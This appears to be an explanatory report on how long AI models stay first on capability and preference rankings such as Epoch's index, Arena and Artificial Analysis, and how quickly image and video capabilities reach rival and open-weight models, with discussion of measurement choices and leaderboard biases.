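# How long AI models stay state of the art, and how fast what they introduce becomes standard

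## What exactly is being forecast?

A generative AI model is a computer program that learns from large collections of text, images, sound or code and produces new material of the same kind. OpenAI's GPT-5 writes text and code, and Google DeepMind's Veo 3 makes video. Developers release new models every few weeks, and the best model for a task usually loses its lead within months. People who buy, build or regulate these systems want to know how long a lead will last. That question covers several different lengths of time, which can differ by years for a single model.

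A *capability* is something a model can do to a stated standard, such as producing a video clip with matching sound. A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts benchmarks by whether their questions are fixed or continually updated, and by whether scores depend on known right answers or people's preferences. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, has fixed questions and right answers. The *state of the art* is the best result that any available model has achieved on a stated measure at a stated date, and a claim to it can't be checked without both. The *frontier* is the group of most capable models at that date.

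Benchmarks become less useful over time, which makes it harder to track how long each leading model stays ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes *saturation*, when models score too high for a test to distinguish between them, and *contamination*, when test questions leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that a benchmark stays useful for one to three years. A record covering many generations of models therefore has to combine many tests or use something other than a fixed test.

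### Models and patterns

A model is a particular set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which stop changing on a particular day. A product name such as "ChatGPT" can stay the same while the model behind it changes, so timing the product doesn't measure how long any one model lasts. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes such services from dated snapshots such as gpt-4-0314, which the vendor promises not to alter. It cites earlier tests in which the June 2023 version of ChatGPT's underlying model handled some tasks differently from the version of three months before.

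A *pattern* is a method or kind of product that other developers can copy. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, shows how a pattern differs from a model. The original version was current only until that May, when DeepSeek issued an update. But R1 also popularised a training method called GRPO, which DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper had described about a year earlier. According to Stanford HAI, the method has a model produce a group of answers, checks them against predefined rules and compares them with one another. This teaches the model to reason without labelled data or a second model acting as critic. Developers can use GRPO without DeepSeek's parameters, so it can stay in use long after everyone has stopped running the January model.

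### Five durations

Suppose a company releases a model called Alder on 1 January 2023. Alder has the top score on a benchmark at release, and it is the first model to test its own answers by running code before it replies. The table shows what happens to Alder and its new method until records end on 1 December 2026. The second row mentions an *open-weight model*, which is a model whose parameters anyone can download and run.

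| Duration | Definition | What happens to Alder | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead duration | From a model's arrival at the top of a measure until another model passes it | A new model beats its score on 20 February 2023 | 50 days |
| Catch-up lag | From the first model to reach a level until a given rival, or group of rivals, reaches it | The first open-weight model matches its score on 1 October 2023 | 9 months |
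| Usage lifespan | The time for which use stays above a set fraction of the model's own peak (here, half) | Use climbs past half its peak on 1 February 2023 and drops below it on 1 December | 10 months |
| Spread time | From the first public showing of a pattern until most leading developers offer it | The fifth of eight leading developers adds self-testing on 1 July 2024 | 18 months |
| Pattern persistence | The time for which a pattern stays in general use, whichever models carry it | Self-testing is in general use from 1 July 2024 and still is when records end | At least 29 months |

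A journalist could truthfully write that Alder stayed state of the art for seven weeks, while an engineer could say that the important things it introduced are still in use.

Each of these durations depends on a definition that somebody has to choose. A lead ends when any other model goes ahead, even one from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1-mini lost first place on Epoch AI's index to OpenAI's o1. A catch-up lag depends on who is catching up. The developer that beat Alder in February needed at most 50 days, while open-weight developers needed nine months to reach the same level. Usage lifespan depends on the share of users chosen as the cutoff, because a model that has lost half its users may keep a tenth of them for years.

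The starting date can matter as much as the end date. Epoch AI lists two dates for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, 20 December 2024 for publication and 16 April 2025 for release of the version it tested. They are 117 days apart, which is longer than any model after GPT-4 has led Epoch's index. A forecaster who counts from the announcement for some models and from the release for others can find a trend that doesn't exist.

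Different people need different rows of the table. Buyers watch the top of the rankings, and VentureBeat says enterprise buyers and developers closely follow one of them, the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In a talk transcribed in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* (2026), a co-founder of that company said its site helps millions of people choose between technologies. A buyer about to sign a one-year contract has good reason to ask whether the chosen model will still lead in month three, though usage lifespan may be the better guide to when staff will want to switch. Researchers who need repeatable results need the exact version to stay available, and a vendor can withdraw it on a single day. A developer with a new feature needs the spread time, which is roughly how long the feature will set the product apart. For policymakers concerned about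 a dangerous capability, the catch-up lag of open-weight models matters most, because nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### How three rankings work

Lead durations and catch-up lags both presuppose a ranking. Three recur in this subject, and their makers build them quite differently.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many benchmarks on one scale. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), borrows from the statistics of school examinations, where examiners must compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and relates them like this:

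expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. The steeper test separates these two models better, but it stops distinguishing between models sooner as they improve, because scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 points of capability, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

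Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the available scores. Two models that took none of the same tests can still be compared through other models that took tests in common with each. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near either end carry little information. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These values are arbitrary, and Epoch explains that only differences between models have meaning and that old scores can shift a little when new data are added. Epoch also concedes that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would make some scores too high.

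In data running to June 2026, Epoch AI ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro first at 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 second at 161.00, but the range of plausible values around each score was more than eleven points wide. Epoch still counts a change of leader whenever a new model's central estimate is higher, though it notes that several leads would last moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

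Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by people's preferences rather than against an answer key. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. Votes cast after the names appear do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Chiang and colleagues turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons. If two models have strengths a and b, the chance that a voter prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), and the published strengths are those that best fit all the votes together. To allow for noise, they rank one model above another only if its entire confidence interval lies above the other's, so several models can share first place.

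Small gaps on this scale mean very little. According to Stanford HAI, Anthropic's best model led in March 2026 with a score of 1,503, while OpenAI's best, fourth among developers, scored 1,481. If the scores are read as chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 22-point lead means voters would choose Anthropic's model over OpenAI's about 53% of the time.

Comparing models has an advantage over grading them when the record is long. Chen and colleagues examined 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month because voters had become harder to please. Yet in 2024 the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. A forecaster who used satisfaction scores would have recorded a decline in models that had not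 changed.

Arena also has weaknesses. Developers can test unreleased models there under codenames, and Stanford HAI relays the objection that a company able to try several variants before publishing one gains an advantage that has little to do with general ability. Arena also changes its rules. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on 12 May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats it had converted into battles, and corrected for two biases in them, one of which favoured the answer on the left. The date a model arrives can also depend on the ranking. GPT-6 Astra joined Arena's web-development ranking on 5 September 2026 and its text ranking on 11 September.

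The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is the simplest to calculate. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, under the same conditions for every model, and takes a weighted average. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, in four groups that each count for 25%: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The most heavily weighted tests, at 15% each, include simulated office projects and changes to real open-source software. Raschka's public gallery of model scores lists Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, at 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four groups. The average of these scores is the model's total of 26.0, give or take rounding.

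A single total is simple, but it can be compared only with totals from the same version. Version 4.0 dropped three tests that companies had long quoted in their marketing, and in June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or reweighted others to favour *agentic* work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. A smaller update that August raised scores slightly, although no model had improved. Artificial Analysis explained that the increase came from better grading. Comparing totals from different versions will therefore show progress, or a lack of it, that comes from changes in the tests, their weights or the grading.

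The rankings can differ on which model leads. In mid-July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first with a score of 60, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although Epoch AI's data through June had placed Fable 5 just behind GPT-5.5 Pro. A forecast of "the next lead" can be checked only if it specifies a ranking.

### Learning from past cases

Once a measure is chosen, forecasters usually start with a *base rate*, which is how often, or after how long, something happened in comparable past cases. If 14 of the last 20 leaders lost first place within 60 days, the base rate for losing it that quickly is 70%, and a forecaster with no other information should use that as the starting estimate for a new leader.

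The forecaster has to decide which past cases are "comparable" to the new one. Those cases are the *reference class*, which here is the 20 past leaders. Suppose that only eight of them date from the past year, and that seven of those eight fell within 60 days. Using only those eight gives a probability of 88%. The smaller class is closer to present conditions, but one different outcome would change the result by more than twelve percentage points. No formula determines which class to use. Epoch AI made a similar choice when it started its list of leaders with GPT-4, released in March 2023, because its scores for earlier models were too uncertain.

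A single very long lead can distort an average. Five invented leads of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 320 days have a *mean*, the sum divided by five, of 100 days, which is longer than four of the five. Their *median*, the middle value, is 50 days. The real record is also lopsided. GPT-4 led for almost a year, while the median lead for its successors is about seven weeks. The median therefore describes an ordinary case better, though the mean is still useful to someone who would lose a great deal if a rare long lead occurred.

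Some durations have not finished when the data end, and statisticians call these *censored*. SAS's *The RELIABILITY Procedure*, a manual for software that analyses how long things last, explains that for a part that still works, we know only that its life exceeds its running time so far. Likewise, we know only the minimum length of the last lead on any list of leads, and of many models' lifespans on a list of usage lifespans.

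Leaving out unfinished cases makes the average lifespan too short, because the longest-lived cases are the most likely to be unfinished. Suppose three models were used for 2, 4 and 6 months, and two others are still in use after 9 and 14. The three finished cases average 4 months. Including the other two at their present length gives (2 + 4 + 6 + 9 + 14) / 5 = 7 months, which is still too low because both lifespans will keep growing. JMP's *Reliability Analysis*, a guide from another maker of statistical software, warns of the same bias and advises keeping the unfinished cases in. The median works better here. It is 6 months however long the last two models stay in use, because both have already passed that mark.

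The end date can also be uncertain. In JMP's example, an engineer inspects a board of computer chips once a week, so a chip that worked at one inspection and is dead at the next failed at some unknown time in between. The dates when developers adopt AI methods are often uncertain in the same way. A developer may adopt a technique in private and mention it only when its next model comes out. The record then gives only an earliest and a latest possible date, so the time a method took to spread should be given as a range.

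## How long has the best language model stayed the best?

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days. None of the models that have led since has stayed on top for 100 days, and their median lead is about seven weeks. These figures, which Epoch AI published in July 2026, are the most careful record of lead durations available. But they depend on several choices that another analyst could reasonably make differently, some of which change the answer by months.

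### Epoch AI's record

The index covers 168 models released since the start of 2023, scored on more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch took those released from GPT-4 onwards, put them in order of release, and picked out each one that scored above everything before it. A lead is the number of days from one such model's release to the next one's. GPT-4's lead therefore ended on the date Epoch gives for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, whether or not anybody noticed at the time. Epoch lists the six longest leads:

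| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

After GPT-4, 17 models held the lead up to June 2026, starting with Claude 3 Opus. The last of them, GPT-5.5 Pro, still led when the data ended, at least 54 days after OpenAI released it.

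Epoch's scores and release dates also show shorter leads. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led for 22 days in spring 2025 before OpenAI's o3 passed it, and Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days at the end of that year.

The leads have not shrunk steadily. Claude 3 Opus and the two leaders after it stayed ahead for 40, 34 and 38 days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and o1 then led for 84, 96 and 98 days. No finished lead since then has lasted more than 61 days. A trend fitted to the leads of GPT-4's successors in March 2025 would have wrongly predicted longer leads.

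Companies hold first place for much longer than individual models do, because the model that overtakes the leader often comes from the same company. OpenAI led for 194 days with o1-mini and o1. Gemini 2.5 Pro then led briefly, before o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro kept OpenAI ahead for another 216 days, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. For a customer whose contract includes each new OpenAI model, the 216-day figure is more useful than the time each model led.

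GPT-4's lead may have been shorter than 352 days. Epoch lists the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023 but gives no score for it. The April 2024 version of Turbo scored 127.57, against 125.82 for the original GPT-4. If the November version was also better than the original, GPT-4 led for only 237 days, which would still be more than twice as long as any other lead.

### How much better must the next model be?

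Epoch counts any rise in score as a change of leader. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 with a score of 150.48, up from 150.00. Their plausible ranges are almost the same (147.41 to 157.34 for GPT-5 Pro and 147.33 to 156.34 for GPT-5), so the scores are very weak evidence that GPT-5 Pro was better. If that change isn't counted, GPT-5's lead lasts until Gemini 3 Pro, which is 103 days instead of 61.

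Two stricter rules show how much this matters. One requires the new model to score at least a full point higher. The other requires its whole range to lie above the old leader's. Applied to Epoch's scores, they give these leads, in days:

| Model | Any higher score | At least one point higher | Ranges do not overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 352 | 352 | 548 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40 | 74 | 196 |
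| GPT-5 | 61 | 103 | 259 |

The last column is better read as the time until a clearly better model arrived, since several models could be statistically tied for the lead by then. Even for that, its test is too strict, because models that take the same tests share some of the same errors, so one can be reliably better than another even when their ranges overlap. The true figure for GPT-5 is probably well short of 259 days, since Epoch expects a significance rule to lengthen leads only moderately. A buyer waiting for a noticeably better model should still expect to wait longer than seven weeks.

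The choice of dates matters too. Epoch counts a model's lead from the day the developer releases the version that Epoch scored. For o3, that was nearly four months after the announcement. Counting from announcements would cut o1's lead to 15 days and give o3 a lead of 172 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro would drop off the list of leaders, because it scored lower than o3, which OpenAI had already announced. Epoch's rule suits buyers, because they can't use a model until it is released.

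Epoch AI's recalculations of old scores have so far barely changed the central estimates. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 137.60 in the data behind the July study and 137.63 in Epoch's separate analysis of the frontier trend. The top of its range changes much more, from 143.04 to 139.43. A shift of a few hundredths would not reverse GPT-5.5 Pro's lead of 0.29 over Claude Fable 5, but new tests could. Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven recently added benchmarks now feed into the index. The July study uses scores as they stood in mid-2026, so someone following the index earlier could have seen a different leader.

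Finally, the index doesn't score models that the public can't use. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and partner organisations were already using it before its public release. GPT-5.5 Pro took first place on 23 April, but it wasn't compared with Mythos. Epoch's leads therefore cover only publicly available models, and a regulator can learn little from them about the models developers keep private.

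### Time at number one on Arena

Leads look shorter on Arena. In January 2026, Smith reported for the news site AIGazine on an Arena analysis of every model that had ranked first since mid-2023. These models stayed first for about 35 days on average. Most had left the top five within five months and the top ten after about seven. By the time of the article, o1 had fallen to 56th place and Claude 3 Opus to 139th.

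This account is second-hand, and Smith does not explain how the analysis treated ties. Readers can check the figures, because Arena has released its full history of published rankings. A rough calculation shows that Arena and Epoch are counting different things. Mid-2023 to the end of 2025 is about 900 days, so an average of 35 days at number one implies about 26 spells there, if one model held the place at a time. Epoch found 18 leaders, including GPT-4, over a longer period.

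Arena records more changes in first place partly because it has more entries. It can list one model twice, with and without extended reasoning, and the two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 took first and second place in February 2026. Collecting votes also takes time, so changes appear later on Arena. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 on Epoch's index on 29 February 2024, but the software developer Simon Willison noted its first win on Arena only on 27 March (Willison 2024).

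The 35-day figure could change a great deal depending on how ties are counted. In October 2025 LMArena, as the site was then called, ranked four models joint first: Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,451 points, two Claude models with 1,446 and 1,445, and GPT-4.5 with 1,441. On points alone, only Gemini was first. If ties count, GPT-4.5 was in first place nearly eight months after its release, even though it had never led Epoch's index, where it scored about five points below o1.

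Smith expected models to spend even less time at the top during 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not fit that pattern. It led Arena's ranking for at least 56 days. It was first in Cherry AI's *Model Rankings* (2026), a copy of Arena's table from 11 February, and still first in Arena's monthly round-up, *March 2026* (2026), and in MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) on 8 April.

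Opus 4.6 has also been slow to fall. In early October, eight months after its release, it ranked third in ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's report of Arena's weekly results. At the end of November it ranked seventh, with a score within two points of its starting score. One model doesn't disprove a claim about most leaders, but it does show that seven months is not a limit.

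### The lead since June 2026

Which model has led since June depends on the ranking. The same was true in late February 2026, when each of the three rankings had a different leader. Arena's voters preferred Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Artificial Analysis index with 57 points to Opus 4.6's 53, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex led Epoch's index, where all three models were within 0.8 points of one another. When models are that close, a small difference in what a ranking measures is enough to change which one leads.

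Epoch's study stops in June, so this report takes the latest changes of leader from the other two rankings. On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Google had opened Carbon only to selected users, so its lead had not yet begun if only publicly available models count.

Carbon led for at most 20 days, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of it by 17 November. Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. A day later it ranked Google's own Gemini 4 Neon third, which scored slightly higher than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. Carbon had fallen from first to fourth or lower in three weeks. Fable 5.2 still led on 18 November, so the full length of its lead is unknown.

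Arena's voters ranked the models differently. In Arena's text ranking of 22 November, Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502. On the chess rating scale that Arena uses, a gap of 25 points means voters would prefer Carbon's answer to Fable 5.2's about 54% of the time. The text ranking measures everyday chat, while half of the Artificial Analysis index is knowledge work and coding. Fable 5.2 was first in Arena's web development ranking.

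The text ranking also shows how hard it can be to say when a lead ended. Arena added Gemini 4 Argon to the ranking around 30 September, and Argon led in early October. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that by the week of 9–15 November, Carbon had passed Argon by four points, with margins of error of ten points for Carbon and five for Argon. By score alone, Argon's lead lasted six or seven weeks at most. But the two were still within the margin of error at the end of November, so if ties count, Argon had been at the top for about two months by then and its lead had not ended.

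New leaders have the least certain scores because few people have voted on them. Carbon's margin of error was ten points after 4,255 votes, while Opus 4.6's was three after more than 84,000. Fable 5.2 entered the mid-November web-development ranking 23 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Two weeks later, when Fable 5.2's votes had risen from 1,215 to 2,159, ITHome reported a gap of two points. A lead dated from a model's first appearance is therefore unreliable until more people have voted.

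### When the index itself changes

The leader sometimes changes without a new model release. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its index, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from fifth place to joint first although the model had not improved. A record built from the published rankings would show a new lead beginning on the day of the revision, and might show another model's lead ending.

Two defensible ways of weighting the same scores can put different models first. In an invented example, one model scores 70 on coding and 50 on office work, and another scores 64 and 57. If coding counts for 60% of the total and office work for 40%, the first model leads by 62.0 to 61.2. If the weights are swapped, the second leads by 59.8 to 58.0.

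Smaller technical choices can have the same effect. The current index includes AA-Briefcase, a test scored with chess-style ratings. Raschka explains that Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from a model's rating and divides by 2,000, so a difference of 100 rating points becomes five percentage points. Dividing by 1,000 would make it ten. For this reason, Raschka stores the date of each set of scores, and his software stops with an error if the index version doesn't match the expected one.

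The top models were nearly tied after the January 2026 revision of the Artificial Analysis benchmark. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that the best score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced the previous one. GPT-5.2 then had 50 points, Claude Opus 4.5 had 49 and Gemini 3 Pro had 48, so a modest change in how the benchmark weights its tests could have put any of the three first.

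The best protection against revisions to the index is to rescore all the old models under one version and then identify the leaders, as Epoch does. The result shows which model was best by today's standards, although buyers at the time were using a different test. That is fine for measuring the pace of progress, but a forecaster predicting which model will top a published ranking next month also has to allow for a revision.

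### Private testing on Arena

Some models may have led Arena because of how their developers entered them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. It found that Arena let a few large developers test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 such versions before releasing Llama 4. Google tested 10 and Amazon 7 in the first three months of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

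Picking the best of several versions' scores raises a model's rating even if the versions are equally good. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of five points, roughly what Carbon's margin of error of ten points implies. The best score among ten identical versions would then be about eight points too high on average, and the best among 27 about ten points too high. Both errors are larger than Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon in late November.

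The Decoder reports a much larger effect from the study's experiments, a gain of around 100 points from ten nearly identical entries. Random error of the size above can't produce that gain, which would require versions that voters rate quite differently or scores based on very few votes. The smaller figure still matters here because it exceeds many of the gaps between first and second place.

The model on the leaderboard may also not be the one people can use. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, and that version ranked near the top. The ordinary version did much worse when Meta submitted it later. Willison was already suspicious of the ranking by then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model he used every day, was only 20th.

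Singh and colleagues also found that Arena did not show all models to voters equally often. On some days models from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen AI. Over the whole period Google received an estimated 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. This data is useful for training. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena-style requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Decoder adds that the extra data slightly lowered results on outside benchmarks, so at least part of the gain came from getting better at pleasing Arena's voters.

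Removing models from Arena also makes it harder to compare a new leader with an old one. Arena compares models that were never matched directly through the opponents they have in common. Each removal takes away some of those opponents, which makes the remaining scores less reliable. Arena had quietly withdrawn 205 of the 243 models from its battles but listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or open-source.

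Private testing probably makes leads look shorter than they are. If a large developer can enter whichever version happened to score highest each time, the previous leader will sometimes lose first place to a model that is no better. Singh and colleagues propose that Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time.

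Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own open-weight models on Arena, so they have an interest in the outcome. They began the study after noticing that voters rarely saw one of those models. They disclose all this in the paper, and also that Cohere ran private tests of its own as part of the research.

Arena disputed the findings, replying that it had helped Meta with pre-release testing just as it had helped many other developers, and that it supports open-source work and publishes its own tools and data. It did not deny the private testing, and in the same month it had announced more than 300 pre-release tests. The disagreement is about whether the practice favours some developers. The counts of private versions and battles are strong evidence that it does, although they only run to April 2025. In September 2025 Arena began selling evaluations to the developers it ranks.

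## How long do new image and video capabilities stay exclusive?

In five well-known cases, a rival offered a comparable image or video feature a median of four months after the first demonstration, and an open-weight equivalent followed a median of one year after it. Measured from the day the public could use the original, the medians fall to two months for rivals and eight months for open-weight equivalents. In two of the five cases, a comparable model was available by the time the public could use the original.

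### Five capabilities

The table starts from the model that made each capability famous. "First shown" is the month the developer published examples. "Public release" is the month ordinary customers could use the model without an invitation, even if they had to pay or live in a particular country.

| Capability | Model | First shown | Public release | First similar rival | First open-weight equivalent |
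|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from a text prompt | DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | Apr 2022 | Sep 2022 | Midjourney V3, Jul 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dec 2022 |
| Readable text inside images | DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | Sep 2023 | Oct 2023 | Midjourney v6, Dec 2023 | FLUX.1 dev, Aug 2024 |
| Editing an image by instruction | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | Mar 2025 | Nano Banana, Aug 2025 | FLUX.2 dev, Nov 2025 |
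| Video from a prompt | Sora (OpenAI) | Feb 2024 | Dec 2024 | Runway Gen-3 Alpha, Jul 2024 | Wan2.1, Feb 2025 |
| Video with matching sound | Veo 3 (Google) | May 2025 | May 2025 | Sora 2, Sep 2025 | MiniMax H3, Jul 2026 |

These dates give the following intervals in months. A negative number means that the rival reached the public before the famous model did.

| Capability | Shown to rival | Release to rival | Shown to open | Release to open |
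|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from a text prompt | 3 | −2 | 8 | 3 |
| Readable text inside images | 3 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Editing by instruction | 15 | 5 | 18 | 8 |
| Video from a prompt | 5 | −5 | 12 | 2 |
| Video with matching sound | 4 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| **Median** | **4** | **2** | **12** | **8** |

The dates are recorded only to the month, so any interval can be off by almost a month in either direction. Which models count as "similar" affects the intervals much more.

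### What counts as similar quality?

For images, the most useful check is Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which rates models from 2022 to 2026 on one chess-style scale. DALL-E 2 scores 542 and the open-weight Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores 548, a difference well within the margin of error. The table therefore uses version 2.1's release in December 2022 as the date an open-weight model matched DALL-E 2. The first Stable Diffusion came out that August, but even the slightly later version 1.5 scores only 455, which means voters would prefer DALL-E 2 about 62% of the time. Midjourney's 2022 versions have no score on this scale, so counting V3 as DALL-E 2's equal is a judgement based on its reputation at the time. If only V4 was good enough, the date for Midjourney would be November 2022, seven months after OpenAI first showed DALL-E 2.

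Readable text is harder to date because a model's overall score doesn't measure it separately. The open-weight Playground v2.5 matched DALL-E 3's score of 776 in February 2024, but it shared the architecture of Stable Diffusion XL, which was poor at lettering. FLUX.1 dev, from the German company Black Forest Labs, could produce legible phrases and scores 841. Midjourney v6 scores 874, though its lettering was less reliable than its pictures. The starting point is also debatable, because Google researchers had shown readable text with their Imagen model in May 2022, and the start-up Ideogram offered it to the public in August 2023, before DALL-E 3.

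The standard for rendering text in images has also kept rising. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (August 2026) reported a 91-point gain in text rendering over the company's previous model. Rivals could match DALL-E 3's short captions within months and still be far from the best text rendering of 2026.

For editing, the table again relies on an indirect measure, which is how well models generate images. OpenAI sold GPT-4o's image technology to developers as gpt-image-1, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. That model scores 1,010 on Artificial Analysis's scale for generating images, compared with 986 for Nano Banana and 1,000 for FLUX.2 dev. All three can edit, but a model that generates images well may not edit them well. FLUX.1 Kontext, which Black Forest Labs built for editing and released in May 2025, may have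 been good enough to end OpenAI's advantage. If so, that advantage lasted two months after release, compared with the table's five. Google had also opened a rougher version of the same feature to developers two weeks before OpenAI's release.

FLUX.2 dev scores ten points below gpt-image-1, a gap that barely affects votes, as it would still be expected to win about 49% of the time. If an equal or higher score were required, FLUX.2 dev would not qualify. The first open-weight model to pass 1,010 was Ideogram 4.0 at its highest quality setting, which scored 1,011 in June 2026. By that standard, the wait from release would be 15 months instead of eight.

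There is less evidence for video. Stanford HAI includes results from VBench-2.0, which scores videos on physics, common sense, human bodies, creativity and how well they follow instructions. Sora scored 58.4% at low resolution, Alibaba's Wan2.1 scored 60.2%, and Tencent's open-weight HunyuanVideo scored 55.3%. The table therefore uses Wan2.1, although HunyuanVideo came out two months earlier. Kling 1.6, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, is the stricter choice because it scored 59.0% and came out in December 2024, the same month as Sora. No comparable score exists for the version of Runway's Gen-3 Alpha that went on sale in July 2024. Gen-3 ranked first for visual quality on another test, Video-Bench, which did not include Sora.

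For video with sound, Sora 2 Pro scored 1,072 on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, close to the 1,094 scored by Google's Veo 3.1, a later model than the Veo 3 that Sora 2 had to match. The best open-weight model, LTX-2.3 Fast from the Israeli company Lightricks, was much further behind. It scored 976 in March 2026, so voters would choose Sora 2 Pro over it about 63% of the time.

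The Chinese company MiniMax closed that gap with H3 in July 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, where each video starts from a supplied picture, H3 scored 1,184 against the leader's 1,191. By then its competitors were a year newer than Veo 3, so H3 was probably well past Veo 3's level. A weaker open-weight model could have reached that level shortly before H3, so the 14-month interval may be slightly too long.

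Looser standards for what counts as an equivalent would change the open-weight result most. If the first Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 Kontext's open version, HunyuanVideo and LTX-2 all counted, the median wait for an open-weight equivalent would fall from eight months to three when measured from release, but only from 12 months to 10 when measured from the first demonstration.

These five cases are a small sample, biased towards famous capabilities. The sample leaves out capabilities that no rival copied, and those that several developers introduced so close together that nobody got the credit. OpenAI made four of the five famous, so the cases may also reflect how one company launches products.

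If these five cases were a random sample, we could say with about 94% confidence only that the median time from first demonstration to rival was between 3 and 15 months. The population median would lie outside the sample's range only if all five cases fell on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The sample is not random, so we should be less confident than that.

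### Sora and the starting date

OpenAI published its first Sora videos on 15 February 2024 and opened the model to paying ChatGPT customers on 9 December, 298 days later. Other companies released video generators in the meantime. Luma AI opened Dream Machine to the public on 12 June, and Runway opened Gen-3 Alpha to all its paying customers on 1 July. Tencent released HunyuanVideo's parameters six days before Sora became available.

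If Gen-3 Alpha counts as a similar rival, OpenAI's exclusivity lasted 137 days from Sora's preview, which is how long it took another company to build a comparable product after seeing that it was possible. Gen-3 Alpha had already been available for 161 days when OpenAI released Sora, so Sora was never customers' only choice.

Previewed models are hard to compare with other models. Outsiders couldn't enter their own prompts into the February version of Sora, and OpenAI chose which clips to publish. By December, OpenAI was selling a faster version called Sora Turbo. VBench-2.0 scored a version of Sora that people could use, so its score doesn't show when a rival matched the previewed model.

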